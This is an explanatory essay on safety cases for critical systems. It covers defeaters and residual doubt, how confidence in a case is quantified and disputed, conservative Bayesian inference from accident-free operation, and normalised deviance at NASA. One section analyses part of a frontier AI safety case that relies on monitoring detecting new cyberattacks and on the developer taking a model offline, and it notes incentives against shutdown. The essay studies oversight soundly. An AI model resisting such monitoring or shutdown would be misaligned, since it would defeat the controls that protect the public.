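If the engineers show that a defeater is false, they have refuted it and the claim stands. If it is true, they must change the system or the argument, unless they judge the flaw insignificant and accept it as a residual doubt. A true defeater may show that the original claim is false or only call it into question.

Refuted defeaters can stay in the case as commentary, so that later reviewers with the same doubt can see the answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why someone raised or dismissed each defeater, how severe its effect could be, and what assumptions the assessment rests on. Reviewers can then check years later whether those assumptions still hold. If the engineers dismissed a doubt because the pump would be used only on hospital wards, and a hospital starts sending pumps home with patients, a reviewer can tell that the doubt needs reopening.

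The people who built the case are poorly placed to find its defeaters, because they tend to look for evidence that they were right. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, propose that the team search first, then colleagues from other teams, then outsiders, with the case revised after each round. They cite an external review that found a missile defence system vulnerable to inadvertent launch. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate team could also write a "countercase" arguing that the system is unsafe. One strong defeater is enough for the countercase to succeed, because the original case holds only if every defeater is answered.

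The search for doubts ends when the engineers are confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby call an assurance case that meets this standard "indefeasible". The standard is demanding, but engineers must still judge whether they have met it, and they may feel just as confident when they have only failed to think of the remaining doubts.

### The doubts that remain

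Barrett and colleagues summarise three kinds of residual doubt from Bloomfield and Rushby's work. They tentatively add a fourth kind, contextual doubt, because the first three concern the safety case itself and the world around an AI system may change quickly.

| Kind of doubt | What it concerns | Invented example for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness | Whether the sub-claims really guarantee the claim above them | There may be hazards besides overdose and air |
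| Evidential | Small weaknesses that may affect several pieces of evidence | Every bench test used the same slightly inaccurate flow meter |
| Interior | Whether a logically valid step is sound in this setting | A rule about how motors wear may not hold for this motor |
| Contextual | Outside conditions that the developer cannot control | Hospitals may start using a thicker drug |

Engineers also have to decide how much each doubt matters. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby say a team cannot call a doubt residual if it poses a significant risk by itself, and must remove or reduce the problem instead. Minor doubts are harder to handle because they can add up. Ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks code might be acceptable when a hundred would not be, so someone has to keep count. Other doubts, such as warnings about programming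 style, are negligible even in large numbers. The final case may contain only negligible doubts and minor ones whose combined risk is below the threshold for concern.

### Numbers for part of an AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried to measure confidence in a fragment of a safety case for frontier AI. The full case claimed that releasing a model would not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model for types of attack that do not yet exist, so the fragment relied on the developer noticing a new type and taking the model offline within seven days. This claim had three sub-claims:

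- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- Staff revise the safety case within five days of the detection.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of its main safety claim becoming false.

Each sub-claim had a piece of evidence and a side-claim. For the third sub-claim, the evidence was a successful test of an emergency procedure, and the side-claim was that the test represented real conditions. One defeater was that staff might not follow the procedure under pressure. A further side-claim, that the three activities would follow one another without delay, brought the fragment to seven components.

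Barrett and colleagues used hypothetical details and assumed 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in the three sub-claims given their evidence. The side-claims reduced these figures to 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying everything together gave about 20% confidence in the seven-day limit. A more pessimistic method, which adds up the doubts instead, gave zero.

They then worked backwards from a target of 95%. If the confidence in each component is p, and the claim needs all seven, then:

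p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

Each component would need about 99.3% confidence, since 95% in each would give only about 70% overall. Larger cases are harder, as a hundred components at 99.3% each would give about 50%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% for some of the judgements involved, such as whether executives would withdraw a model despite the cost.

To make such judgements more repeatable, they tried replacing human experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The copies each played a role, such as economist or futurist, and revised their estimates over up to five rounds. The panel considered eight doubts about the cyber case and rated seven of them between 62% and 73% likely to be true. One of these was that developers would have incentives not to shut a model down. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but copies of one model can all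 make the same mistake. The method had done well in a trial on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, though that is only indirect evidence of how well it judges a safety case.

### When not to multiply

Multiplying confidences makes sense only if the claim needs every component. With several independent arguments for the same claim, the doubts multiply instead. Bloomfield and Rushby take the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, which could cause unpredictable behaviour if a fault activated it. If testing gives 95% confidence and analysis of the code gives 90%, the doubts are 5% and 10%. When the two methods fail independently, the combined doubt is:

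0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

Confidence in the claim is therefore 99.5%. A second argument of this kind raises confidence, whereas another necessary component can only lower it.

The choice of formula can matter more than the numbers that go into it. Bloomfield and Rushby apply several formulas to three sub-claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the sub-claims support the main claim | Overall confidence |
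|---|---|
| All three are necessary, with no assumption about how they are related | at least 55% |
| All three are necessary and independent | 61% |
| Each covers a separate and equally important part of the problem | 85% |
| All three support the whole claim, but the weaker two add nothing new | 90% |
| All three support the whole claim independently | 99.7% |

Barrett and colleagues used two methods from Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier work. Since August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby have no longer recommended these methods for general use, because both give very low figures for large cases and take almost no account of how the sub-claims support the main claim. But they think multiplication is right for the seven-day example, where each activity depends on the success of the one before. The 99.3% result therefore holds for that fragment, but it is not a general requirement for safety cases.

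Even there, the multiplication is somewhat pessimistic. If monitoring took two days to detect an attack, the first sub-claim would be false, but the developer could still meet the seven-day limit by revising the safety case in four days instead of five.

### The dispute over quantified confidence

Graydon and Holloway, whose critique both groups discuss, examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. They made small changes to examples published by the methods' inventors and found that every method could give implausible results. According to Barrett and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway also found that the inventors usually illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them in controlled experiments or against historical cases. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone recommended them as part of the basis for approving a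 critical system.

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods fail because they assess whether an argument is sound and how much confidence it deserves at the same time. In Assurance 2.0, assessors decide whether the argument is sound before calculating anything. The original formulas still gave odd results. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged in 2024 that deleting a whole branch of an argument raised the calculated confidence, although they expected human assessors to notice the gap.

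Bloomfield and Rushby say their new formulas are not vulnerable to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but the formulas can still give strange answers. In the example of unreachable code, they allow for doubt about whether testing and analysis are diverse and independent enough. With 90% confidence that they are, overall confidence falls from 99.5% to about 90%, below the 95% from testing alone. Yet by Bloomfield and Rushby's own formula for overlapping evidence, confidence should not fall below 95% even if the analysis adds nothing. Passing a known set of counterexamples is also weaker evidence than a record of correct predictions, which no method in this dispute yet has.

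Most practitioners seem to share the scepticism. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) draws on interviews with 19 of them. Barrett and colleagues report that 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods, one had a positive view, and five had no opinion or were unclear. The sample is small, but it suggests that a calculated confidence figure would not persuade many of the people who write and review safety cases.

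Teams can also game numerical scores. One proposal is to count defeaters, so that a case with eight out of ten resolved scores "8|10". A team could raise that to "98|100" by adding 90 trivial defeaters and refuting them all. *Defeater Cards* warns about defeaters that inflate confidence and about numerical measures that create an illusion of rigour.

Words can also be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, decision-makers interpreted an assessment of "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure. But they do not want a single number to replace the argument. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they argued that no single measurement can capture confidence, and they later stressed that the calculated values mean little except in comparison with one another.

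The most defensible use of these estimates is to compare possible improvements. In the seven-day example, raising confidence in monitoring from 48% to 90% would nearly double the overall figure, while raising confidence in the revision procedure from 81% to 90% would increase it by only about a ninth. The team should probably work on monitoring first, even if all the estimates are somewhat wrong.

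### Margins and barriers

Some doubts remain even when people record them carefully. To accept a residual doubt about the monitoring, people must estimate the risk from a new type of attack that goes undetected for more than a day, and nobody can know in advance what that attack would do. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, which engineers in older industries pursue partly by designing systems that can survive some of their own mistakes.

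The simplest protection is a safety margin. A crane operator might lift loads of no more than two tonnes with a cable that breaks at ten. The cable will then hold even if someone has misjudged the weight of a load or the steel is weaker than expected. The operator does not need to know which of these errors is likely. But a margin on the cable does not help if the hook breaks.

A pessimistic assumption builds a similar allowance into the analysis. An analyst might assume that a nurse takes ten minutes to answer the pump's alarm, although most take two. If the patient would be safe after ten minutes, the analyst does not need to know exactly how quickly nurses respond.

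Defence in depth provides further barriers in case one fails. Suppose a chemical plant has two automatic shutdown systems, either of which can prevent an explosion, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same demand is:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Now suppose that 5% of each system's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a maintenance error that a technician repeats on the second system. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The chance that both fail becomes:

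0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005, or about one in 20,000

That is about 50 times the first answer, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes. A third system of the same kind would hardly help if the same causes disabled it too. A different kind of barrier that failed once in 100 demands, for unrelated reasons, would reduce the risk to about one in two million, even though it would be ten times less reliable than either of the original two systems.

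A single event can also defeat barriers that appear separate in the design. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the tsunami flooded most of the emergency diesel generators at once.

The 5% is an uncertain estimate. At one joint failure in 20,000 demands, the plant could operate for decades without one, so the engineers could learn little about the true share from its record. They should therefore list the possibility of a shared cause as a defeater against the claim of one in a million. They can then investigate specific causes, for instance by checking whether the two systems use the same sensors, power supply or maintenance staff.

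The fallback claims described earlier give similar protection within the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby's example uses safety integrity levels, which run from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. Under the industrial standard IEC 61508, a protective system should fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands at level 3 and fewer than one in 100 at level 2. An assessor might have only 90% confidence that a system reaches level 3 but, after further work, 99% confidence that it reaches at least level 2.

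If the assessor assumes certain failure wherever neither claim holds, the fallback claim lowers the bound on the failure rate from about one in ten to:

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.012

That is about one in 85. Most of it comes from the last 1%, so further evidence about the worst case would now be more useful than further evidence for level 3.

### Too much caution

Excessive caution can also make a safety case worse. The taskforce that reviewed British nuclear regulation in 2025 complained of such caution. Bloomfield worked on how to assess the software proposed for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor's protection systems. He and Rushby warn that too much conservatism fills safety cases with unnecessary evidence and can even lead assessors to reject good systems. In a longer case, reviewers have more to read before they reach the doubts that matter.

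Pessimistic assumptions also multiply. An analyst who doubles the estimated risk at each of ten steps produces a figure about 1,000 times too high, even if each doubling looked modest. If the analyst doubled the risk of another hazard at the same plant only twice, that risk would be overstated by a factor of four. The first hazard could then look far worse than the second even if it was less likely, and the operator might spend money on the wrong one. Stating a best estimate and showing each allowance separately would let a reviewer see this distortion.

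A precaution against one hazard may also increase another. The pump's engineers could guard against overdose by making the limiter stop the motor at the slightest increase in speed. That would make the overdose sub-claim easier to defend, but the pump would stop more often when nothing was wrong, leaving patients without a drug they depend on.

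## How much confidence does accident-free operation justify?

Once a system is in use, each flight or shutdown that goes well is some evidence that its safety case was right. But when the claimed failure rate is very low, this evidence is weak, because a system far worse than claimed would probably have the same clean record.

### The limits of testing

Suppose a system passes n independent tests in a row. If its probability of failure on demand is q, its chance of passing them all is (1 − q)ⁿ. An assessor working at 95% confidence rules out any failure rate that would have given the system less than a 5% chance of this record. Solving for the limit gives:

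(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

By this rule, 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate no higher than about one in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6, and *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the exact number of tests for one in 1,000 as 4,602. A table in the IEC 61508 standard, reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), is based on the same arithmetic and requires 300,000 failure-free demands to support a rate of one in 100,000 at 95% confidence.

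The 95% means that a system worse than the limit would have failed at least one of the tests 95% of the time. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being good enough. If nearly every system tested were bad, most of those that passed could still be bad.

Regulators expect critical aircraft systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that nobody can demonstrate such rates by testing before deployment. They did not consider the target unreasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

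An observer who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for t hours without failing, should give only even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds on a billion more.

Fixing faults tends to improve reliability more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose engineers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and removing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about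 once in 5,000 years of running.

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by requiring less reliability from each part. At Sizewell B, the original target for the software in the main reactor protection system was one failure in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup system. Regulators accepted the less demanding target, and later testing supported it with high confidence.

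### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference combines an operating record with what the assessor already believed, perhaps because of the design, the code analysis or the history of similar systems. But the standard method needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend so many judgements. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the beliefs they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 100,000. It then makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with those beliefs.

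The two-term formula for a new system gave the risk before its first use. A clean record improves both terms, since it raises confidence in the claim and makes the worst alternatives hard to believe. After 1,000 uses without failure, the alternatives look like this:

| True failure rate | Chance of 1,000 uses without failure | Rate multiplied by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.0000004 |
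| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.00037 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.00009 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.00001 |

The last column indicates how much each possibility could add to the risk of the next use. A system that failed once in 100 uses would almost certainly have failed by now, while one that fails once in 100,000 adds little. The worst alternative that the assessor must still entertain is about 1/n, here one in 1,000, and at that point the last column equals about 1/(e × n), where e is approximately 2.718. Weighting it by the doubt about the claim, relative to the confidence in it, gives an approximate upper bound on the risk of the next use:

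q_L + (1 − p_L) / (p_L × e × n)

As before, q_L is the claimed failure rate and p_L is the assessor's confidence in it. Bishop and colleagues published an example that serves as a check. With 80% confidence in one in 100,000, they found that an assessor needs about 1,000 accident-free uses before believing a bound of one in 10,000. The approximation gives:

0.00001 + 0.2 / (0.8 × 2.718 × 1,000) ≈ 0.0001

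Nine-tenths of that bound still comes from doubt about the claim.

For the airliner with a claim of one in a billion, 99% confidence and a worst case of one in 1,000, the bound falls as follows:

| Flights without an accident | Worst alternative still to consider | Bound on the risk of the next flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 270,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 26 million |
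| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 730 million |

Most of the allowance for doubt is gone after ten million flights, whereas the 3/n rule would require three billion. The smaller number depends on the 99% prior confidence, so it is only as sound as the reasons for that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good development method could justify such confidence. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor started with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give about 92%, and reaching 99% would take 98 successes in a row on comparable projects.

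The bound also never falls below the original claim, however long the clean record. An assessor who is 99% confident that the probability of failure is no more than one in 2,000, and can say nothing more, still has a bound of one in 2,000 after a million failure-free uses. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues thought most experts would find this too pessimistic. They therefore let the assessor assign some probability to the system having no faults at all, which may be credible for a simple, thoroughly verified program. If the assessor assigns 50 of the 99 percentage points to that possibility, the bound after 1,000 failure-free uses falls to about one in 5,300.

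### Staged deployment

Operators often start a new system on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) model this practice mathematically, using self-driving vehicles as their example. They calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation for which the chance of an accident stays within a limit the decision-maker has accepted.

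The risk over a long period needs its own calculation because the bound for a single use is a poor guide to it. In the example with 80% confidence, the bound after 1,000 uses was one in 10,000. If that were the true rate, the chance of an accident in the next 10,000 uses would be 63%. The worst-case chance over those uses is only about 23%, because the assessor still thinks the claim is probably right, and if it is, accidents will be rare throughout.

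Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a vehicle's driving system has no dangerous faults, but has no idea how often it would cause accidents if it did. After any number of safe trips, the chance of an accident in the same number of further trips is at most about 2.6%. If the operator will accept only a 1% chance of an accident in each new stage of operation, each stage can add a little over a quarter of the trips made so far. After 10,000 safe trips, the next stage could contain about 2,900. A fleet making 100 trips a day would complete it in a month, and a fleet making 1,000 a day would complete it in three days, so the operator has to slow the fleet's growth or delay it until enough safe trips have accumulated.

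Staging the rollout means fewer accidents happen before anyone can respond, though it does not make the vehicles safer. If a fault causes an accident once in 10,000 trips, a fleet making 100 trips a day will have its first accident after about 100 days on average, while a fleet making 100,000 trips a day will have about ten on the first day.

When the first stage begins, the vehicles have no operating record. In the same example, the chance of an accident in that stage could be as high as 10%, however few trips it contains, because the assessor has not ruled out a system that fails immediately. Evidence from simulations and closed tracks has to reduce that doubt before the vehicles reach public roads, where other people share the risk.

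Even with strong prior confidence in a system's safety, demonstrating that it is safe can require a lot of accident-free operation. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite a calculation that a type of self-driving car would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than the average American driver. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take five and a half years to drive that far. With 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than that target, conservative Bayesian inference reduces the requirement to 69 million miles. The odds that the cars meet the target then start at 9 to 1 and need to reach 19 to 1, so the fatality-free record only has to roughly double them.

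### Tests that are not independent

All these calculations assume that each use is a fresh trial with the same chance of failure. Daniels and Tudor think this assumption is usually wrong for software, which does not wear out or corrode. They describe a program that works 65,535 times and fails on the next run because a counter overflows. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020. The 3/n rule would have supported a failure rate of about one in 12,000 hours, and the program would have failed the next day.

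Defenders of software statistics accept that a program which fails in certain circumstances will always fail in them. The uncertainty, they argue, comes from not knowing which circumstances cause failure or when they will arise. This answers the objection that software failures are not random, but the two examples still show that a long record can contain no relevant test. Running a million copies of the leap-year program for one hour in June would produce a million hours of operation without testing how the program behaves in February.

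Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied reliability assessment when the assessor suspects that tests are related. Their model adds a second unknown, the chance that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. In the extreme case, every test repeats the result of the first. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses would then have a 99.9% chance of passing any number of tests.

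They found that the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs can rise at first, reach a peak and then fall towards zero as failure-free tests accumulate. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. An assessor wants a failure rate no higher than one in 10,000 and starts with three possibilities:

- **85%:** the system fails once in 100,000 uses, and the tests are independent.
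- **10%:** it fails once in 1,000 uses, and the tests are independent.
- **5%:** it fails once in 1,000 uses, but every test repeats the result of the first.

In a second version, the assessor moves ten of the 85 percentage points to a system with no faults. Confidence that the system meets the target then changes as follows:

| Tests without failure | No chance of a fault-free system | 10% chance of a fault-free system |
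|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% |
| 5,000 | 94% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 88% |
| 500,000 | 10% | 68% |
| 1,000,000 | under 1% | 67% |

The early tests eliminate the second possibility, so confidence rises. But even the good system should have failed about five times in 500,000 independent tests. By then, tests that cannot detect failures are a better explanation for a perfect record. A fault-free system would also produce a perfect record, so confidence does not collapse if the analysis allows for that possibility.

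Salako and Zhao's result depends on two conditions. The assessor must give some probability, however small, to positive correlation, meaning that successes tend to follow successes and failures to follow failures. The assessor's beliefs about the failure rate must also form a continuous distribution, with no separate probability that the rate is exactly zero. Their preliminary results for systems that may be free of faults suggest that doubt about independence matters much less for such systems. Negative correlation, as when testers alternate hard cases with easy ones, made no noticeable difference.

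The falling curve is a worst case, not a prediction of what a reasonable assessor would believe. In Salako and Zhao's examples, it stays close to the ordinary calculation for a while, and for longer when the assessor starts with more confidence. It does show that more tests of the same kind cannot settle a doubt about the tests themselves. Salako and Zhao want assessors to look for problems that "masquerade" as failure-free operation, such as unrepresentatively easy tests or a faulty method of checking the results.

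Some of these problems are common. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the same two researchers list inputs that cluster in a region where the program fails, a first failure that corrupts the program's memory, and conditions that steadily worsen, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather. They also found cases in which a few failures leave the assessor more confident than none would, because an isolated failure followed by successes shows that not every test repeats the first result. Even so, each failure greatly increases the further testing needed to support the same claim.

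### Changes to the system

Under the strictest reading of the statistics, any change to the software restarts the count of failure-free hours. Daniels and Tudor insist on this unless keeping the old data can be justified. They add that a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failure is not equivalent to one that fails ten times in that period and is fixed each time. Neither program has a known fault at the end, but the second probably has more undiscovered faults.

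A repair can also make a system less reliable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount, so confidence in the repaired system requires a new, long period without failures. That is hard to achieve for products such as AI models, which developers may replace within months.

Discarding the whole record would waste evidence if the new version closely resembles the old one. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, developed a way to use earlier operation when engineers can argue that a change was an improvement. The strength of that argument then limits how much the old record is worth. For instance, an assessor might believe that the old version failed no more than once in a million uses, and be 95% confident that an update has not made it worse. If the worst credible rate for a bad update is one in 1,000, the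 bound for the next use is:

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00005, or about one in 20,000

Another ten million uses of the old version would barely change this figure, because nearly all of it comes from doubt about the update. A thousand failure-free uses of the new version would bring it down to about one in 49,000.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply similar reasoning to self-driving vehicles that receive new software or move to another country. They consider it useful for planning to project safety from the trend in disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the vehicle, but they reject such projections as a basis for safety decisions. A disengagement is not an accident, and the rate could fall because of easier routes or more trusting drivers as well as better software.

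### Changes in the conditions of use

A system can also become less reliable without any change to it. Daniels and Tudor attribute the loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 to a change in how the software was used after Ariane 4. The earlier flights had not tested the software under the new rocket's conditions.

When engineers know how the mix of demands in service will differ from the mix in testing, they can calculate a bound that accounts for the difference, as Bishop and Povyakalo show in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. The correction can be large. Suppose a vehicle passes 30,000 test trips, of which 1% are at night. The 3/n rule supports a failure rate of one in 10,000 for that mix. But if the vehicle can fail only at night, only the 300 night trips count, and they support a rate no better than one in 100 for night driving.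 A taxi company that used the vehicle at night for half its trips could claim only one in 200, which is 50 times worse than the rate for the test mix.

### Gaps in the data

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine what operating records leave out. They consider a safety monitor that either allows a self-driving vehicle's planned movement or intervenes to stop it. The monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by allowing a dangerous movement. A log that records only "failure" does not distinguish between the two, although the second is likely to be far more dangerous.

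Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor who tries to compensate by interpreting such a log pessimistically can still make dangerously optimistic claims. This is partly because an assumption that is cautious for one purpose may not be cautious for another. In an earlier paper, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), they derived the worst-case chance that a system will complete a given number of future uses without failure, including for systems that have failed before. The beliefs that produce this worst case differ from those that produce the lowest confidence in a failure rate, so assessors have to work out the worst case again for each claim they want to make.

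Analysts still need judgement to interpret more detailed logs. If the monitor makes the vehicle brake and there is no collision, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation, and any error in the simulation carries over into the record. Salako and Muhammad's calculations assume that these reconstructions are reliable enough.

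Another response is to estimate a separate failure probability for each type of situation. *CUBICS* (2026) does this for machine-learning components in vehicles, updating the estimates as evidence arrives. With a single average, a good record on dry motorways can mask a poor one in heavy rain. But dividing the record leaves less evidence for each situation. A million failure-free uses support a failure rate of about one in 330,000 overall. If they are spread evenly over 100 situations, they support only about one in 3,300 for each, unless the assessor can argue that success in one situation is evidence about another.

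## Why do organisations with good safety records become less careful?

An assessor can calculate how little a clean record proves when failures are rare. The people who run the system seldom do that calculation, and a long run without accidents can make them less careful. They may take the lack of accidents as proof that a known fault is harmless. Even when nobody has noticed a fault, pressure to save money and time can gradually weaken safeguards. Rare failures also give people little to learn from and make safety spending look wasted.

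### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint was sealed by a main rubber O-ring and a backup, and under the original design hot gas should not have damaged either. Engineers had known for more than four years that it sometimes did. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced their decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, new edition 2015) and called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated departures from a safety standard because no disaster follows.

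| When | What engineers found | How they explained or judged it |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened slightly when it should have tightened | The rings would still seal it |
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a main ring on the second flight | The protective putty had a flaw, which they could correct |
| 1984 | Erosion appeared on several flights | The rings had survived worse in tests |
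| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot showed that gas had passed two main rings | Such cold was exceptional |
| April 1985 | A main ring had failed to seal and gas had eroded its backup | The ring was probably faulty when fitted, and a stricter leak check would catch the next one |

Each decision looked reasonable beside the one before it because the engineers were comparing new damage with the worst damage they had already accepted, instead of with the original standard of no damage. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that they "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". NASA barred further launches after the last of these findings, but then waived the restriction for every flight.

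The warnings were also hard to interpret at the time. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes some as mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one without, and engineers concluded that their repair had worked. It describes others as weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually erosion became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the boosters were behaving as predicted.

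On the evening before the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, urged NASA to wait. According to Motherboard's *How Mistakes Were Made*, the NASA manager Larry Mulloy asked whether they wanted him to launch "next April". Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the engineers had too little data on the effects of cold to persuade NASA, but NASA's own files held more than the engineers presented. The presidential commission later found heat damage to the boosters' sealing rings on four of the 21 launches at 16°C or above, and on all of the few colder launches.

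The commission suspected that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks because they had got away with it before. Vaughan disagrees. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her conclusion that nobody was playing "Russian roulette", because engineering analysis and the success of later flights had convinced people that flying was safe. NASA did ground the Shuttle for faults it thought could destroy it, such as a cracked fuel duct, and everyone at the agency knew about the O-rings, which supports her view.

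After Challenger, NASA moved or retired the managers responsible, but 17 years later it lost Columbia after foam from the fuel tank struck the wing. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about a tenth of the flights with usable pictures. "We were comfortable with it," the Shuttle programme manager said a few days after the accident. The repetition under different managers supports Vaughan's view that the cause lay in how NASA worked, rather than in managers gambling with safety. She points to a culture that put schedules first when a danger was ambiguous, and to senior reviewers who relied on the project engineers for their information and so approved what those engineers had already accepted.

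Those at NASA who sincerely believed the shuttle was safe were still misreading the evidence. By the 3/n rule, 24 flights without a loss supported only the claim that the loss rate was below about one in eight. The O-ring erosion was also evidence against the design. NASA had argued that a ring eroded by a third of its radius had a safety factor of three, but Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all.

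### Near misses in the laboratory

NASA's history alone cannot show that survival by itself makes people bolder, because the agency was also short of time and money. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested the idea on students and on NASA employees and contractors. Participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which only luck had prevented failure. They rated the manager about as highly for the near miss as for the success.

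In further experiments, participants who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than those who did not. They felt that the danger was lower, although they had not necessarily reduced their estimate of the probability of failure. Past success can be a good reason to reduce that estimate, and a bolder choice might then be correct, but these participants seem to have become bolder without reducing it. A company could therefore keep the same figure in its risk register for years while its staff acted as if the figure had fallen.

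Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* describes a later study by the same two researchers and Matthew Cronin, which found the effect in specialists in risk and natural disasters as well as in members of the public. In both groups, people who had escaped a flood by luck chose less insurance than others, and some chose none. People who had escaped a hurricane were less willing to evacuate for the next one.

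*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) counts a good outcome as a near miss only if it depended on chance, which excludes heroic rescues. Dillon explains in *Close encounters* that a near miss makes people less careful when they see it as proof of resilience, and more careful when it shows them how close they came to harm. For example, people might become less careful after a hurricane turns away at sea, but more careful after one destroys the house next door.

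Guessing coin tosses correctly can make people bolder, even though it teaches them nothing about the next toss. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, participants who had guessed more tosses correctly took riskier bets on later ones in three experiments, and said they were more willing to bet in another. The first experiment, which used a yes-or-no measure of risk-taking, did not detect the effect.

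Most of these choices were hypothetical or had small stakes, and people made them alone. Evidence from real hazards is less consistent. Dillon cites a study of two hurricanes in 1996, in which Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that people in South Carolina who had evacuated unnecessarily for the first did not ignore the second as a result. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter* reviews research on farmers, in which some studies found more caution after a near miss and others found less. Survival probably often makes people less careful, but not reliably enough to assume it of a particular workforce.

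### Drift under pressure

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described how safety can decline without warning. In his account, people at work have some freedom in how they do their jobs, within three limits. The company fails beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and the work is unsafe beyond the third.

Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier methods, and both tend to move the work towards the safety limit. They quickly notice when money runs short or people are exhausted, but they may not notice the safety limit until they cross it. Staff try small variations in their daily work and keep those that save time or effort, so even random variations move the work in a consistent direction.

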